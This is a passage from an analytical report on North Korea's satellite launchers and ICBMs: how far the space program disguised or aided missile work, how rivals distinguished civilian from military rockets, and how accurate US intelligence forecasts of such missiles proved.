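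The larger Taepodong-2 exploded about 42 seconds into its only launch under that name, in July 2006. North Korea fired six other missiles within the same 14 hours, which suggests a political message more than an attempt to reach orbit. It never published a picture or description of the rocket, so outsiders still don't know what the rocket was meant to do.

North Korea was much more open about its next launch, of the Unha-2 in April 2009. It told the international aviation and shipping bodies when it would launch and where the first two stages would fall, and it released a video afterwards. Those stages came down about 540 and 3,200 km away, inside the announced zones, but the third stage and the satellite fell into the Pacific. Before the first Unha-3 launch, in April 2012, North Korea invited foreigners to inspect the rocket at Sohae, its new launch site on the west coast. That rocket failed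 after about 100 seconds. The second Unha-3 put a satellite into orbit that December, after its third stage made a difficult turn to avoid populated territory, but the satellite never stabilized or sent a signal. North Korea launched another satellite from Sohae in February 2016, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea's Dongchang-ri Satellite Launch Site Activity Detected*.

The next satellite launch came seven years later, with a new rocket, the Chollima-1. *Another Failed Satellite Launch at the Sohae Satellite Launching Station*, published by Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the official explanations for the failures that followed.

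| Date | Rocket | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | Taepodong-1 | Third stage failed |
| July 2006 | Taepodong-2 (purpose unknown) | Exploded after about 42 seconds |
| April 2009 | Unha-2 | Third stage failed |
| April 2012 | Unha-3 | Failed after about 100 seconds |
| December 2012 | Unha-3 | Reached orbit, but the satellite did not work |
| February 2016 | Unha-3 | Reached orbit |
| May 2023 | Chollima-1 | Second-stage engine failed to start properly |
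| August 2023 | Chollima-1 | Failed during third-stage flight |
| November 2023 | Chollima-1 | Reached orbit |
| May 2024 | "New-type" launcher | First stage exploded |

North Korea has tried nine times to reach orbit, not counting the 2006 launch, and has succeeded three times. 38 North's *Surpass the Cutting Edge* (2024) gives the same count.

### The missiles of 2017

North Korea tested three ICBMs in 2017: two Hwasong-14s in July and a larger Hwasong-15 in November. Both types use versions of a liquid-fuel engine that North Korea calls "March 18", after the date of a ground test that year. The most powerful version produces about 80 tonnes of thrust, according to 38 North. Some experts told Reuters they thought the design came from the Soviet RD-250 family of engines.

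Little of this resembles the Unha and its cluster of Nodong engines. 38 North's *The Next Big Thing?* (2022) notes that four small extra engines steer the Unha's first stage, while the Hwasong-15 steers by swivelling its main engine. The missiles also travel on mobile launchers. In the 2017 tests, crews set each missile on a detachable stand and moved the launcher away before firing to protect it from an explosion.

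In 2013 Elleman had already thought a new missile more likely than a converted Unha. He pointed to the mock-ups of a mobile long-range missile that North Korea had paraded in April 2012, the same month as the first Unha-3 launch. But his objection to the Unha's weight looks weaker now, because the Hwasong-17, an ICBM that North Korea first paraded in 2020, weighs over 100 tonnes fuelled and is launched directly from its vehicle. Open Nuclear Network's *24 March 2022 DPRK ICBM Test* estimates that the missile and vehicle together weigh about 250 tonnes. In that test they appear to have moved only about 1,100 metres from the building where crews probably fuelled the missile, so the Hwasong-17 may not be able to hide far from its base.

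North Korea first showed the engine in a September 2016 test, which state media presented as a step toward a rocket that could carry satellites to geostationary orbit, the high orbit where a satellite stays above one point on the equator. Less than ten months later, the engine flew on an ICBM. No satellite launcher used it until 2023, and North Korea has not yet attempted a geostationary launch.

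That order of events makes the 2016 announcement look like a cover story for a missile engine. The announcement could also have been true, if incomplete, because an engine of that size suits both missiles and satellite launchers. 38 North's 2024 article treats it as a sign that North Korea planned to launch satellites with storable propellants, which do not boil off as liquid oxygen does. China has done so for decades. The same article lists 19 crewed flights, all successful, by a Chinese rocket from a family built on ICBM technology. The missile plainly came first, but nothing in the public record shows whether the engineers had a satellite launcher in mind in 2016.

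The satellite launches could have helped the missile program by giving engineers practice. Before July 2017, they were North Korea's only flights of liquid-fuel rockets with more than one stage. Four of the six rockets got through first-stage separation, a step that the Hwasong-14 then completed on its first flight. Engineers also practiced guiding a rocket for much longer than a medium-range missile flies, tracking it, and collecting its data.

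North Korea may also have reused a small upper stage from its satellite launchers in its missiles. Elleman thought the Unha-3's third stage was probably similar to the second stage of Iran's Safir satellite launcher. An engine of that kind could have powered the Hwasong-14's small liquid-fuel second stage, but no published evidence settles whether one did. Such an engine would have been too weak to be more than a stopgap.

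All three of North Korea's ICBM flights in 2017 succeeded, a better start than the early American, Soviet, Chinese and French missiles had. Experience from the satellite launches could help explain this, but so could the missiles' Soviet-derived engine and the test flights of the Hwasong-12, a single-stage missile with the same type of engine. These influences are hard to separate without testimony from the engineers. At most, the satellite launches probably spared North Korea a few failed missile tests.

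The satellite launches did not help North Korea learn to bring a warhead back through the atmosphere. None of the rockets is known to have carried a re-entry vehicle. According to Open Nuclear Network, every North Korean ICBM test up to March 2022 also flew steeply upward instead of following the path an attack would take. A warhead on a steep path enters the atmosphere at close to full speed, but it heats up for a shorter time than one entering at a shallow angle.

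### Two missile tests declared as satellite work

North Korea launched one rocket on 27 February 2022 and another on 5 March. They climbed to between 560 and 620 km and landed 270 to 300 km away. North Korea said its space agency, the National Aerospace Development Administration, was testing parts for a reconnaissance satellite. The agency said it had checked the cameras, the data link and the devices that control which way a satellite points, and that the rockets had photographed the ground from the height at which the satellite would operate.

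The observed flights fit that account reasonably well. As a rule, a missile can climb to half its range, so one that reached 620 km could probably fly about 1,240 km, which would make it medium-range. Outside analysts, including 38 North, concluded that North Korea had used medium-range missiles to carry the cameras. Reaching 620 km takes about 3.3 km/s, less than half the speed an ICBM needs.

On 10 March the Pentagon contradicted that account. Kirby said in *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary John Kirby on Recent DPRK Missile Tests* that both launches had involved a new ICBM, first seen at a parade in October 2020. Neither launch had shown an ICBM's range. The Pentagon thought North Korea was evaluating the missile before a full-range test "potentially disguised as a space launch". The only new ICBM at that parade was the Hwasong-17, as 38 North's *Burying the Lede* points out, so these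 were its first flights.

The declaration had hidden the type of rocket, and so had hidden the end of a pause in ICBM testing that had lasted since November 2017. But it may have been partly true. The United States didn't say what the rockets carried, and North Korea may have put a camera on an ICBM. The United States also didn't say whether a complete Hwasong-17 had flown or only its first stage. If the missile was complete, the crew could have kept the flight short by loading less propellant or shutting off the engines early.

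The devices for pointing a satellite may also have had a use in missiles, because the small final stage that releases several warheads at separate targets needs similar controls. Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, had said in January 2021 that the country was researching guidance for missiles with several warheads. Later North Korean reports on the tests mentioned cameras and data transmission but not the pointing devices, which is at most weak evidence that the devices were meant for missiles.

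North Korea's reasons for hiding the missile are also uncertain. 38 North suggested that Pyongyang might have wanted to limit the political reaction and the risk of new sanctions. North Korea probably expected US intelligence to recognise the rocket, in which case the declaration may have served mainly to give China and Russia an excuse to oppose action at the UN. The United States announced its finding to make it harder for North Korea to pass off a future ICBM test as a space launch. It did not publish the underlying data, so the identification rests on its judgement, which it said it had reached in close coordination with South Korea and Japan.

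North Korea stopped hiding its ICBM tests within a month of presenting a Hwasong-17 test as satellite work. On 24 March, after a launch on 16 March failed at low altitude, it fired a missile to a height of about 6,250 km and announced a successful Hwasong-17 test. Reaching that height takes a speed of about 7.9 km/s, which is enough to carry the same payload more than 15,000 km, the range that Japan's defence minister gave. This announcement may have been misleading as well. Colin Zwirko of NK News found signs that the official video came from 16 March, and some in South Korean military intelligence suspected that the missile was an older Hwasong-15 with a light payload.

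### Missile engines in a satellite launcher

The Chollima-1, which first flew in May 2023, took its main engines from the missile program. Photographs suggested that its first stage had the same two engines, each with two nozzles, in the same arrangement as the Hwasong-17's, according to 38 North's *First Flight of North Korea’s “Chollima-1” SLV Fails* (2023). An analyst quoted by Reuters thought the Chollima's design had nothing in common with the Unha's. The missile program had given North Korea a much better first stage. 38 North estimated that even an unmodified Hwasong-17 could put about 400 kg into a 500 km orbit, twice the Unha's payload.

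The upper stages were new and apparently designed for satellites, with long, low-thrust burns. They caused the first two of the three flights in 2023 to fail, while the missile engines below them worked on all three.

By this time the satellites were openly military. North Korea described the payload, Malligyong-1, as a reconnaissance satellite that would watch American and South Korean forces. 38 North's *Modest Beginnings* (2023) predicted that its images would be good enough to spot new construction or a large gathering of ships, but not to measure individual missiles. The satellite passed over the Korean peninsula only every five days, so regular coverage would need about five of them. The military benefit would be modest but real, which gave North Korea a reason other than missile testing to launch satellites.

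A Chollima-1 launch can still give the missile program useful data. The Korea Times (2023) reported that the November launch counted as a test of the Hwasong-15 and -17 at the best angle of climb. This is partly right, because North Korea flies its ICBMs almost straight up, while a satellite launch puts the same engines on a flatter path and adds to their flight record. But it tests only the first stage, because the rocket's upper stages and payload have no counterpart on the missile. By 2023 North Korea could fly the missile itself, and in 38 North's view it no longer needed satellite launches as a front for ICBM development, because it had been testing ICBMs openly since 2017.

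North Korea conducted no satellite launches between February 2016 and May 2023, but in that period it fired scores of ballistic missiles, including four new types of ICBM. This supports the view that its missile program did not rely on satellite launches for its progress.

### The change to liquid oxygen, and Russia's part in it

In May 2024, North Korea blamed its latest failed satellite launch on a new first-stage engine that burned liquid oxygen and "petroleum", presumably kerosene. This combination is common in satellite launchers because it performs well, but missile forces gave it up decades ago. *North Korea says it tried new fuel in satellite launch* (Reuters, in Cyprus Mail, 2024) also notes that North Korea's ICBMs typically do not use this combination.

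38 North found the choice surprising because North Korea already had a proven missile engine that could have launched bigger satellites at less cost and risk. Each launch would also have added to the engine's flight record, which would have helped an ICBM force with few test flights. If North Korea had valued its satellite launcher mainly as a missile test, it would have kept that engine. Giving it up suggests that by 2024 it wanted a better satellite launcher for its own sake, perhaps partly to match South Korea's Nuri, which burns the same propellants.

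The evidence for the change is thin, however. North Korea has not published the rocket's design, and the engine has flown only once, very briefly. Beyond Parallel doubted that the rocket was new and assumed that earlier North Korean launchers had also burned liquid oxygen. The nitric acid reportedly found in the recovered Unha-3 tank contradicts that assumption for the Unha. But the rocket of May 2024 could still have been a Chollima-1 with a different first stage.

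Many South Korean officials think the engine came from Russia. Kim Jong Un met Vladimir Putin at a Russian space centre in September 2023, and Putin indicated that Russia would help North Korea build satellites. After the successful launch that November, South Korean intelligence told legislators that North Korea had sent Russia blueprints and data from its two failed launches and received an analysis in return.

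*Modest Beginnings* doubted that Russian help was decisive, because the 69 days between the meeting and the launch were too few to supply, install and test new equipment. The article added that South Korea tends to play down what North Korea can do alone. These are good reasons to doubt that Russia supplied hardware, but they don't rule out the help South Korean intelligence described, since experienced engineers could study flight data in a few weeks.

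The evidence that Russia supplied hardware is somewhat stronger for the 2024 launch. Before that launch, in May, a South Korean official said that many Russian technicians had arrived and that North Korea was running more engine tests than expected. *Failed North Korea satellite launch engine points to Russian role* (Shin, 2024) reported that South Korea's spy agency saw signs of Russian assistance. *North Korean spy satellite explodes at launch* (NV, 2024) reported that the agency had found no indication that North Korea had developed a liquid-oxygen engine itself. South Korean media named the RD-191, from Russia's Angara launcher, as a likely candidate, but no public evidence confirms this. In 2025 the agency also assessed that Russia was helping with satellites and launch technology in return for support in the Ukraine war. Nearly all of these claims come from the South Korean government,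 so they don't corroborate one another. Even if Russia did supply the engine, a liquid-oxygen engine would do very little for North Korea's missiles.

### Sohae since the last launch

Kim had promised three more satellites in 2024. As of early December 2026, North Korea had made no known attempt to launch one since the failure in May 2024.

North Korea has kept building at Sohae, though. Reuters' *New pier completed at North Korea rocket launch site, satellite imagery shows* (2025) reports that the site has a new pier with about 350 metres of docking space, which the satellite company ICEYE said could receive larger rocket parts than the railway can. Beyond Parallel's *Engine Test Preparations and Modernization at Sohae Satellite Launching Station* describes a new assembly hall about 200 metres long, big enough for any of North Korea's satellite launchers or missiles, and a tunnel of almost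 700 metres that was still unfinished in September 2025. Progress has been uneven, and the older launch pad stood idle. 38 North's *Villages Bordering Sohae Satellite Launching Station Razed* reports that North Korea demolished two villages next to the site in March 2026, either for security or to make room for expansion.

The Sohae space launch complex is also a weapons site. North Korea has tested large solid-fuel motors there since late 2022 and fired a short-range missile from a silo there in March 2023. In September 2025, Kim watched a test of a carbon-fibre motor that state media linked to the country's nuclear forces. The motor's stated thrust of 1,971 kilonewtons, about 200 tonnes, exceeds the roughly 180 tonnes that Open Nuclear Network estimated for the Hwasong-17's first stage. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea conducts rocket engine test at Sohae space launch complex*,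 another solid-fuel motor, tested on 29 March 2026, was for ICBMs that could reach the US mainland. North Korea publicised both tests as weapons work.

A liquid-fuel engine test that appears to have taken place at Sohae in mid-May 2026 is harder to interpret, because North Korea did not announce it. Beyond Parallel recorded a similar unannounced test in April 2024, weeks before the last satellite launch. Between 15 and 18 July 2026, workers resurfaced the coastal pad that every Chollima launch had used. NK News saw this as the latest sign of preparations to resume launches, according to the South Korean newspaper report *北, 동창리 서해 발사대 정비”…정찰위성 준비 가능성* (김, 2026). Workers had last resurfaced the pad in June and July 2023, and a launch followed that August.

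No launch followed in the summer or autumn of 2026. This should not be very surprising, since North Korea's own notice to shipping was the only reliable warning of past launches, according to 38 North's *Sohae Satellite Launching Station* (2024). The satellite program is probably delayed rather than abandoned, because a new five-year plan, announced in February 2026, calls for more advanced reconnaissance satellites and for weapons to attack enemy satellites.

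The missile program has meanwhile advanced without it. North Korea unveiled another ICBM, the Hwasong-20, in 2025. In October 2026 it launched a manoeuvring "hypersonic" missile, which Panda (2026), in *How North Korea’s newest ‘hypersonic’ missile could foil adversary defenses*, considers its most significant new strategic weapon since the Hwasong-20. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine as Trump sought Kim meeting*, reports that satellite images from November point to another test of a long-range missile engine.

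### Disguise, spillover and hedging

The evidence that North Korea disguised missile work as space work is strong for 2022 but weak for the satellite launches themselves. Elleman found that the rockets launched in 1998, 2009 and 2012 all flew on paths suited to a satellite, not a warhead. Three later or repeat attempts put satellites in orbit. The July 2006 launch failed too early to classify. The September 2016 engine test may have been a second case of disguise, but proving that would require evidence that North Korea had no satellite launcher in mind at the time.

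Satellite launches probably helped North Korea's missile program modestly before 2017. They taught engineers about staging and guidance, but the missile program got its main engine elsewhere. Since then, most of the visible benefit has gone from the missile program to the satellite launchers. If North Korea uses liquid-oxygen engines for its next satellite launch instead of returning to the March 18 engine, the launch would help the missile program even less.

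Hedging, or keeping a satellite program partly as a way to build a missile sooner, is harder to judge than disguise or spillover, because it depends on what North Korea's leaders were planning. It is most plausible for the years around the 1999 moratorium, when missile tests had stopped and developing a large rocket would have kept a missile option open. But North Korea launched no satellites during those years either, and by April 2012 it was parading a separate long-range missile. A government already building such a missile has little need for a satellite launcher as a reserve, and North Korea has had ICBMs since 2017.

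## How did rivals decide what a satellite program was for?

In September 1998, two weeks after North Korea's Taepodong-1 flew over Japan, the US State Department concluded that North Korea had tried and failed to put a very small satellite into orbit. Japan's Defense Agency studied the same flight and judged a missile test more likely. The two governments were allies and had both tracked the rocket, but the physical evidence was ambiguous enough that what each already believed about North Korea could affect its conclusion.

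### Judging the hardware or the leaders

A government can judge a rival's rocket by what the hardware could do or by what the rival's leaders seem to want. Either way, it needs evidence that the rival has not staged. The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed a way to sort such evidence in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) summarises. Jervis separated signals, which an actor can send easily whether or not they are true, from indices, which are evidence that is too hard to fake or too much a part of the actor to change.

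A government that announces a peaceful satellite launch is sending a signal. A rocket that turns level at 500 km and burns its last stage to reach orbital speed provides an index, because a payload left in orbit cannot test a warhead's re-entry. But reaching orbit proves only that the state wanted a satellite in orbit that day, and the state may still have other plans for the engines.

People also differ in which evidence they notice. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Yarhi-Milo used more than 30,000 documents to study how American officials judged Soviet intentions under Presidents Carter and Reagan, and how British officials judged Nazi Germany's. Intelligence agencies concentrated on weapons, which they had the staff and data to count. Political leaders relied more on their existing beliefs and on vivid impressions from meeting the other side. Leaders who already distrusted a rival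 could dismiss even a major sacrifice as a trick. None of these cases involved satellite launchers, and Yarhi-Milo did not ask which observers were right. But the finding suggests a president and an intelligence analyst could draw different conclusions about a program's purpose from the same launch.

### When are the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart?

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so having both explains little about whether rivals can agree to limit a technology. The paper rates each technology on two scales.

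Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. It depends on how much the military and civilian versions differ in appearance, development, and deployment, and on how long it takes to convert one to the other. When distinguishability is low, a state needs closer inspection to catch cheating. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration makes inspection more dangerous, because inspectors who come to check one weapon will also see much that is unrelated to it.

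| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects for agreement: rockets since 1970 | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology; rockets before 1970 fit here too |
| Many uses | Agreement possible if inspectors' access is limited: ships, aircraft | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones since 2006 |

Long-range rockets are expensive and have few uses, mainly carrying warheads or satellites. Vaynman and Volpe therefore rate them low on integration throughout, but give them different ratings for distinguishability before and after 1970. In 1962, US intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programs used the same boosters and launch sites. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Washington wanted inspectors at both space and missile sites. Moscow refused, and the talks failed.

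By the early 1970s, satellite launchers had grown larger, still used liquid fuel and flew from well-known sites, while ICBMs had moved into underground silos. A 1971 US estimate easily distinguished the two, and American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to changes in the rockets rather than to better spy satellites, because the estimate cited physical differences and separate development.

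Their evidence comes from two superpowers with mature programs, but a state with one family of large rockets looks more like the Soviet Union of 1962. North Korea has moved in the opposite direction from the superpowers, since its Chollima-1 launcher, unlike the older Unha, seems to share first-stage engines with its ICBMs. Iran's Ghaem-100, with its solid motors and mobile launcher, would also rate low on distinguishability. The scale also measures whether outsiders can recognise a weapon, not whether a civilian launch teaches weapon designers anything.

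### What a single launch reveals

Trajectory is the best evidence about a single launch, because it is hard to fake and foreign radars can track it. The direction of launch also helps. According to Open Nuclear Network's *Strong Indicators of DPRK's Next Satellite/ICBM Launch* (2022), North Korea normally fires missiles east and had launched south only when aiming for orbits that pass near the poles.

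A steep flight that falls short of orbit is harder to interpret. North Korea declared its launches of 27 February and 5 March 2022, which flew this way, as satellite tests. Open Nuclear Network called such flights a rare way to test satellite equipment. But it found it plausible that North Korea's engineers wanted to check the equipment on short flights first, because the country's last two satellites had reportedly begun to tumble soon after reaching orbit.

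At least part of the payload was real in that case. One of the photographs North Korea released matched a place in Anju, about 45 km north of the launch area, so a camera had probably flown as declared. The Pentagon identified the rocket that carried it as a new ICBM, but outsiders would have learned nothing about the rocket by verifying the photograph.

A government can easily give advance notice of a launch, although doing so gives rivals time to position ships and aircraft. North Korea gave none in 1998. In 2009 it gave notice and promised to follow the international space treaties, which Elleman thought was a response to the reaction to its earlier launches. The purpose of the launches had not changed. Inviting foreign observers is a slightly stronger sign of a civilian program, because they can look at the hardware. The visitors North Korea invited in April 2012 saw the Unha-3 and a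 model of its satellite, but they were not present for the launch.

A satellite that sends back useful pictures is hard to fake, but a failed one is weak evidence of a program's purpose because beginners build bad satellites. North Korea's 2016 satellite seemed to regain control after tumbling. A North Korean official said it had transmitted 700 photographs within a day, but Open Nuclear Network could not verify this.

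### What the wider program reveals

Outsiders can learn more about a satellite program's purpose from who runs it than from any single flight. In Brazil, an institute controlled by the air force developed the satellite launcher, and a general who had headed the institute's parent centre said in 1983 that turning the launcher into a missile would be "relatively easy, although not as easy as some may think". *Emerging National Space Launch Programs* (Chow 1993), a RAND study for the US Defense Department, cites the remark as evidence of the program's military connection. In North Korea, state media credited a February 2022 test to both the space agency and the Academy of Defense Science, which develops the country's missiles.

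Analysts first have to identify the right organisation. *Iran's Satellite and the IRGC Space Program* (Lewis and Hinz, 2020) describes two Iranian space programs, one civilian and one run by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Hinz says that for years one camp insisted the civilian program was harmless and the other insisted it was an ICBM program, and that the argument distracted both from the IRGC's own rockets. Hinz had worked out that a launch site near Shahrud belonged to a separate organisation, but the finding drew little interest. In April 2020 the IRGC put a satellite in orbit, using a new solid motor as the second stage.

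Engines and propellants indicate what a state could build. In War on the Rocks, Elleman and Fitzpatrick cited the low-thrust upper stages of Iran's Safir and Simorgh launchers as evidence that the rockets were not ICBMs in disguise. Schiller told RFE/RL that work on a bigger main engine, different from those Iran already had, would change the assessment. This would have been a good test for North Korea, whose September 2016 engine met Schiller's description and flew on an ICBM before any satellite launcher used it.

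Mobile launchers and concealed sites are stronger signs of a weapon, because a space agency gains little from either. Re-entry tests also suggest a warhead, but Chow notes that engineers in civilian programs gain some of the same experience by bringing experiments and film capsules back from space.

### Would it be cheaper to buy a launch?

Chow compared the cost of building a rocket with the cost of buying launches. If buying was cheaper, commerce was a poor explanation for the rocket. Chow chose Brazil because its figures were the most available, and made generous assumptions. Between 1988 and 1991, the world market open to small launchers had been at most eight light satellites a year. Chow assumed 56 light satellites a year, half of them on small launchers, with Brazil winning four of those 28 launches.

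Four launches would bring in about $20 million a year, of which about 30 per cent, or $6 million, would remain after running costs. Chow required a return of 10 per cent a year above inflation. At that rate, receiving $6 million a year for 15 years is worth about $46 million on the day the launches begin, but Brazil still had to invest about $89 million to finish the rocket. After allowing for the wait before the first sale, Chow calculated that Brazil would recover about a third of its money. The results below are in 1992 dollars. A "regular" launcher is one that can lift more than about 2.7 tonnes to low orbit.

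| Brazil's business | Profit or loss | Investment recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Small launchers | $50 million loss | 35% |
| Small and regular launchers, with foreign licences | $250 million loss | 30% |
| Small and regular launchers, without licences | $850 million loss | 20% |
| Small and regular launchers plus missile sales, with foreign help | $70 million profit | Over 100% |
| Small launchers plus missile sales | Up to $250 million profit | Over 100% |

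Only the versions with missile sales made money, and only if the main suppliers stayed out of the missile trade. The figures also assumed that Brazil's rockets would be as reliable as its competitors'. Early American small launchers had needed 57 flights on average to reach 75 per cent reliability, and four of India's first seven flights had failed. If Brazil's rockets were ten percentage points less reliable than its competitors', the share recovered from small launchers would fall by about two-thirds.

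Chow tried to answer the other reasons governments have for building a launcher. A country that wants prestige, Chow argued, could build satellites instead, which raise fewer fears. It didn't need to worry about being refused a launch, because suppliers with very different politics were competing for business. And a small launcher wouldn't make the country self-sufficient, because it can't reach the high orbit where communications satellites go.

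These answers overlook some reasons for a country to build its own launcher. Chow conceded that a launcher brings prestige, and a home-built satellite on a foreign rocket has never impressed the public as much. Military satellites usually fly in low orbits, which a small launcher can reach. Assured access matters most for them, because a foreign supplier might refuse to launch them or learn too much about them. Israel had this reason for building the Shavit. North Korea could hardly have bought a launch for a satellite meant to watch American forces, whereas South Korea bought launches from SpaceX for its own reconnaissance satellites. The argument fits Iran less well, since Russia has launched several satellites for it.

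The economic test helps reject the excuse that a state needs foreign rocket technology to make money from space. Failing it is much weaker evidence of a missile plan, because genuine space programs fail it too. In Brazil's case the suspicion had some basis. Chow reports that during the country's secret military nuclear program, planners intended to develop a 3,000 km missile from the satellite launcher. Brazil never built that missile or got the launcher into orbit.

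### The evidence in four known cases

The table applies each kind of evidence to four cases and gives the conclusion that an observer might have drawn at the time.

| Evidence | India's SLV-3, 1980 | Iraq's Al-Abid, 1989 | North Korea, August 1998 | North Korea, February–March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Later judgement** | Real satellite launch; its first stage went into a missile | The start of a long-range missile program | Real satellite launch, which failed | ICBM tests, probably carrying a camera |
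| Trajectory | Satellite: reached orbit | Unclear: upper stages were dummies | Satellite: flew towards orbit | Missile: steep, well short of orbit |
| Payload | Satellite: 35 kg | Missile: no satellite | Satellite: very small | Satellite: camera images |
| Advance notice | Satellite: publicly known project | Missile: announced afterwards | Missile: none | Missile: none |
| Foreign observers or partners | Satellite: German and American help | Missile: no observers | Missile: no observers | Missile: no observers |
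| Who ran it | Satellite: civilian agency | Missile: military industry | Unclear | Missile: weapons academy took part |
| Propellant | Missile: solid | Missile: Scud engines | Missile: Nodong and Scud engines | Unclear: rocket not shown |
| Launch site | Satellite: fixed pad | Satellite: fixed pad | Satellite: fixed pad | Missile: near Pyongyang, away from the space centre |
| Re-entry test | Satellite: none | Satellite: none | Satellite: none | Unclear: payload fell back to Earth |
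| Working satellite | Satellite: yes | Missile: none flown | Unclear: lost in the launch | Unclear: no orbit attempted |
| Economic test | Missile: fails | Missile: fails | Missile: fails | Unclear: no one would sell the launch |

Trajectory never gave a wrong indication of what a rocket was doing. That record is partly circular, though, because analysts classify the 1998 launch as a satellite attempt largely by its path. The launch site gave a correct indication in both North Korean cases but a wrong one in Iraq. In 2022 it was probably the best public clue, since a satellite team would have had little reason to leave its own space centre.

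In 1998, the absence of advance notice and observers made a real satellite launch look like an attack weapon. The propellant was also misleading that year, because a poor country will build its first satellite launcher from whatever missile engines it has. Missile engines are therefore better evidence of what the country can manufacture than of what the launcher is for. In 2022, the payload misled in the other direction by making weapons development look like a satellite program.

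Nearly all the evidence indicated that India's program was for launching satellites. This was correct but incomplete, since India later used the launcher's first-stage motor in the Agni missile. Only the propellant and the economics suggested a military use, and they would have suggested it just as strongly if India had never built a missile.

Evidence from a launch can reveal that it was a disguised missile test, but not how much a missile program will learn from the flight. The size and type of the motors are a better guide to that, whatever anyone intends. Hedging is even harder to detect, because a leader who only wants the option of building a missile may not have ordered anything that a satellite could photograph.

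### Why Japan and South Korea drew less alarm

Japan's space program looks more suspicious than North Korea's did in 1998 if judged by propellant, re-entry and economics. Japan launched its first satellite in February 1970 on an all-solid-fuel rocket. Its later M-V, which flew from 1997 to 2006, was a solid-fuel launcher of about 140 tonnes, heavier than any of North Korea's ICBMs. In 2003 an M-V launched the Hayabusa probe, whose capsule returned from an asteroid in 2010 and survived re-entry at about 12 km/s, compared with roughly 7 km/s for an ICBM warhead. Japan retired the M-V partly because it was expensive.

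American analysts knew that such rockets could become missiles. Hayes (1997), in *Space Power Interests*, reproduces a table from a study for the US government that lists Japan, India and Israel among the states that in 1993 could develop missiles from space launchers, and adds South Korea by 2010. Chow nevertheless left Japan out of the RAND study because it was an established launch provider. Japan was also a founding member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, the voluntary arrangement among supplier states to restrict missile exports.

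Japan had given outsiders other evidence of its intentions. University scientists ran the solid-fuel program and published their work. Japan's parliament resolved in 1969 to use space only for peaceful purposes, a rule it relaxed in 2008. The first launcher flew without a guidance system, partly because politicians feared that guidance would look like missile work. Above all, Japan had no ballistic missiles and had opened its nuclear facilities to international inspection. It holds enough separated plutonium for many bombs, so it has the option of building them. But a long-range missile without a nuclear warhead is a very expensive way to deliver half a tonne of explosive, and inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing work on the warhead.

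South Korea accepted tighter limits, largely because the United States insisted. In 1979 it agreed to limit its missiles to a range of 180 km, and later versions of the agreement also restricted its solid-fuel launchers. Its first successful satellite launcher, the Naro, had a Russian-built first stage that burned kerosene and liquid oxygen. The successful launch, in January 2013, was televised. North Korea's Unha-3 had reached orbit seven weeks earlier, and the UN Security Council condemned that launch. North Korea had already complained of a double standard before the Naro's first flight in 2009.

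The limits on South Korea's solid-fuel launchers ended in 2020, and the limits on its missiles ended in 2021. In December 2022 the South Korean military flew a solid-fuel rocket without telling the public beforehand, and described the flight as a step towards launching satellites. In another country, the military operator, the solid fuel and the lack of notice would all have counted as evidence of a missile, yet foreign governments hardly reacted. However, South Korea already had missiles that it displayed openly, so it had less reason to disguise one as a satellite launcher.

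### The rocket or the relationship?

Rivals seem to have judged a satellite program by both the rocket and their relationship with the country building it. Japan would have caused more alarm than North Korea if they had considered only the rocket. But Washington also put pressure on its friends. Chow records that Taiwan scrapped its launcher in 1990 after the United States refused to supply the booster technology. The United States also pressed South Africa to give up a rocket, and it limited the range of South Korea's missiles for four decades. The rocket seems to have determined whether Washington worried, while the relationship determined whether it responded with a quiet refusal or with sanctions.

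Nuclear weapons explain part of the difference. North Korea tested its first in 2006, and a satellite launcher is far more threatening if the state that owns it has nuclear weapons to put on it. But in the cases of Israel and Iran, relations with Western governments mattered more. Israel was widely believed to have nuclear weapons when it launched the Shavit in 1988, yet Western governments objected much less than they later did to Iran, which had none.

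A government can reasonably consider its relationship with the country building the rocket, since an ally's missile is less likely to be aimed at it. But a rocket motor can remain in use after the government that paid for it changes its policy. Chow argued that promises to give up missiles have the same weakness, because governments change and engineers who have kept their skills in a space program can return to missile work quickly. The West German and American engineers who helped India may have been right about the people they worked with, but the motor still ended up in a missile.

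## How accurate were US forecasts of missiles built from satellite rockets?

Since the 1990s, US intelligence agencies have tried to predict when a hostile state would have a missile that could reach the United States, and most of their forecasts have involved satellite launchers. The dates they predicted after 1998 were usually too early. North Korea first tested an ICBM in 2017, and it was not built from a satellite launcher. Iran had not tested an ICBM by 2015, a date US officials had cited since 1999.

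### The 1995 estimate

In November 1995 US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate, a statement of their joint judgement. They concluded that no country besides the declared nuclear powers would acquire a missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada in the next 15 years. According to the summary, reprinted in Lindsay and O'Hanlon's *Defending America*, the analysts saw no evidence that Iran wanted an ICBM and thought Iran could not build one before 2010 even if it wanted to.

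In 2024, the CIA released a redacted version of the full text, *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995). It includes a more pessimistic case, in which North Korea might have an operational ICBM with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 km as early as 2010. The analysts thought this would require a more aggressive program than they considered likely and faster progress than they considered possible.

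US forecasters judged that if a hostile state with nuclear ambitions developed a satellite launcher, that would be a "key indicator" of a possible ICBM program. They also judged that a state that bought a launcher and converted it would probably not save much time, because it would have to fit new guidance and a re-entry vehicle to an unfamiliar rocket and use up several rockets in testing.

The main forecast was correct: by November 2010 no new country had a missile that could reach the 48 states, and North Korea's first ICBM test came more than six years later. The forecast about satellite launchers was less accurate. The analysts thought almost all the countries then seeking nuclear weapons were unlikely to be able to develop a launcher within 15 years, even with substantial foreign help. North Korea tried to launch a satellite less than three years after the forecast, and Iran put one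 in orbit in February 2009. The forecast allowed for exceptions, but these were two of the countries that worried Washington most.

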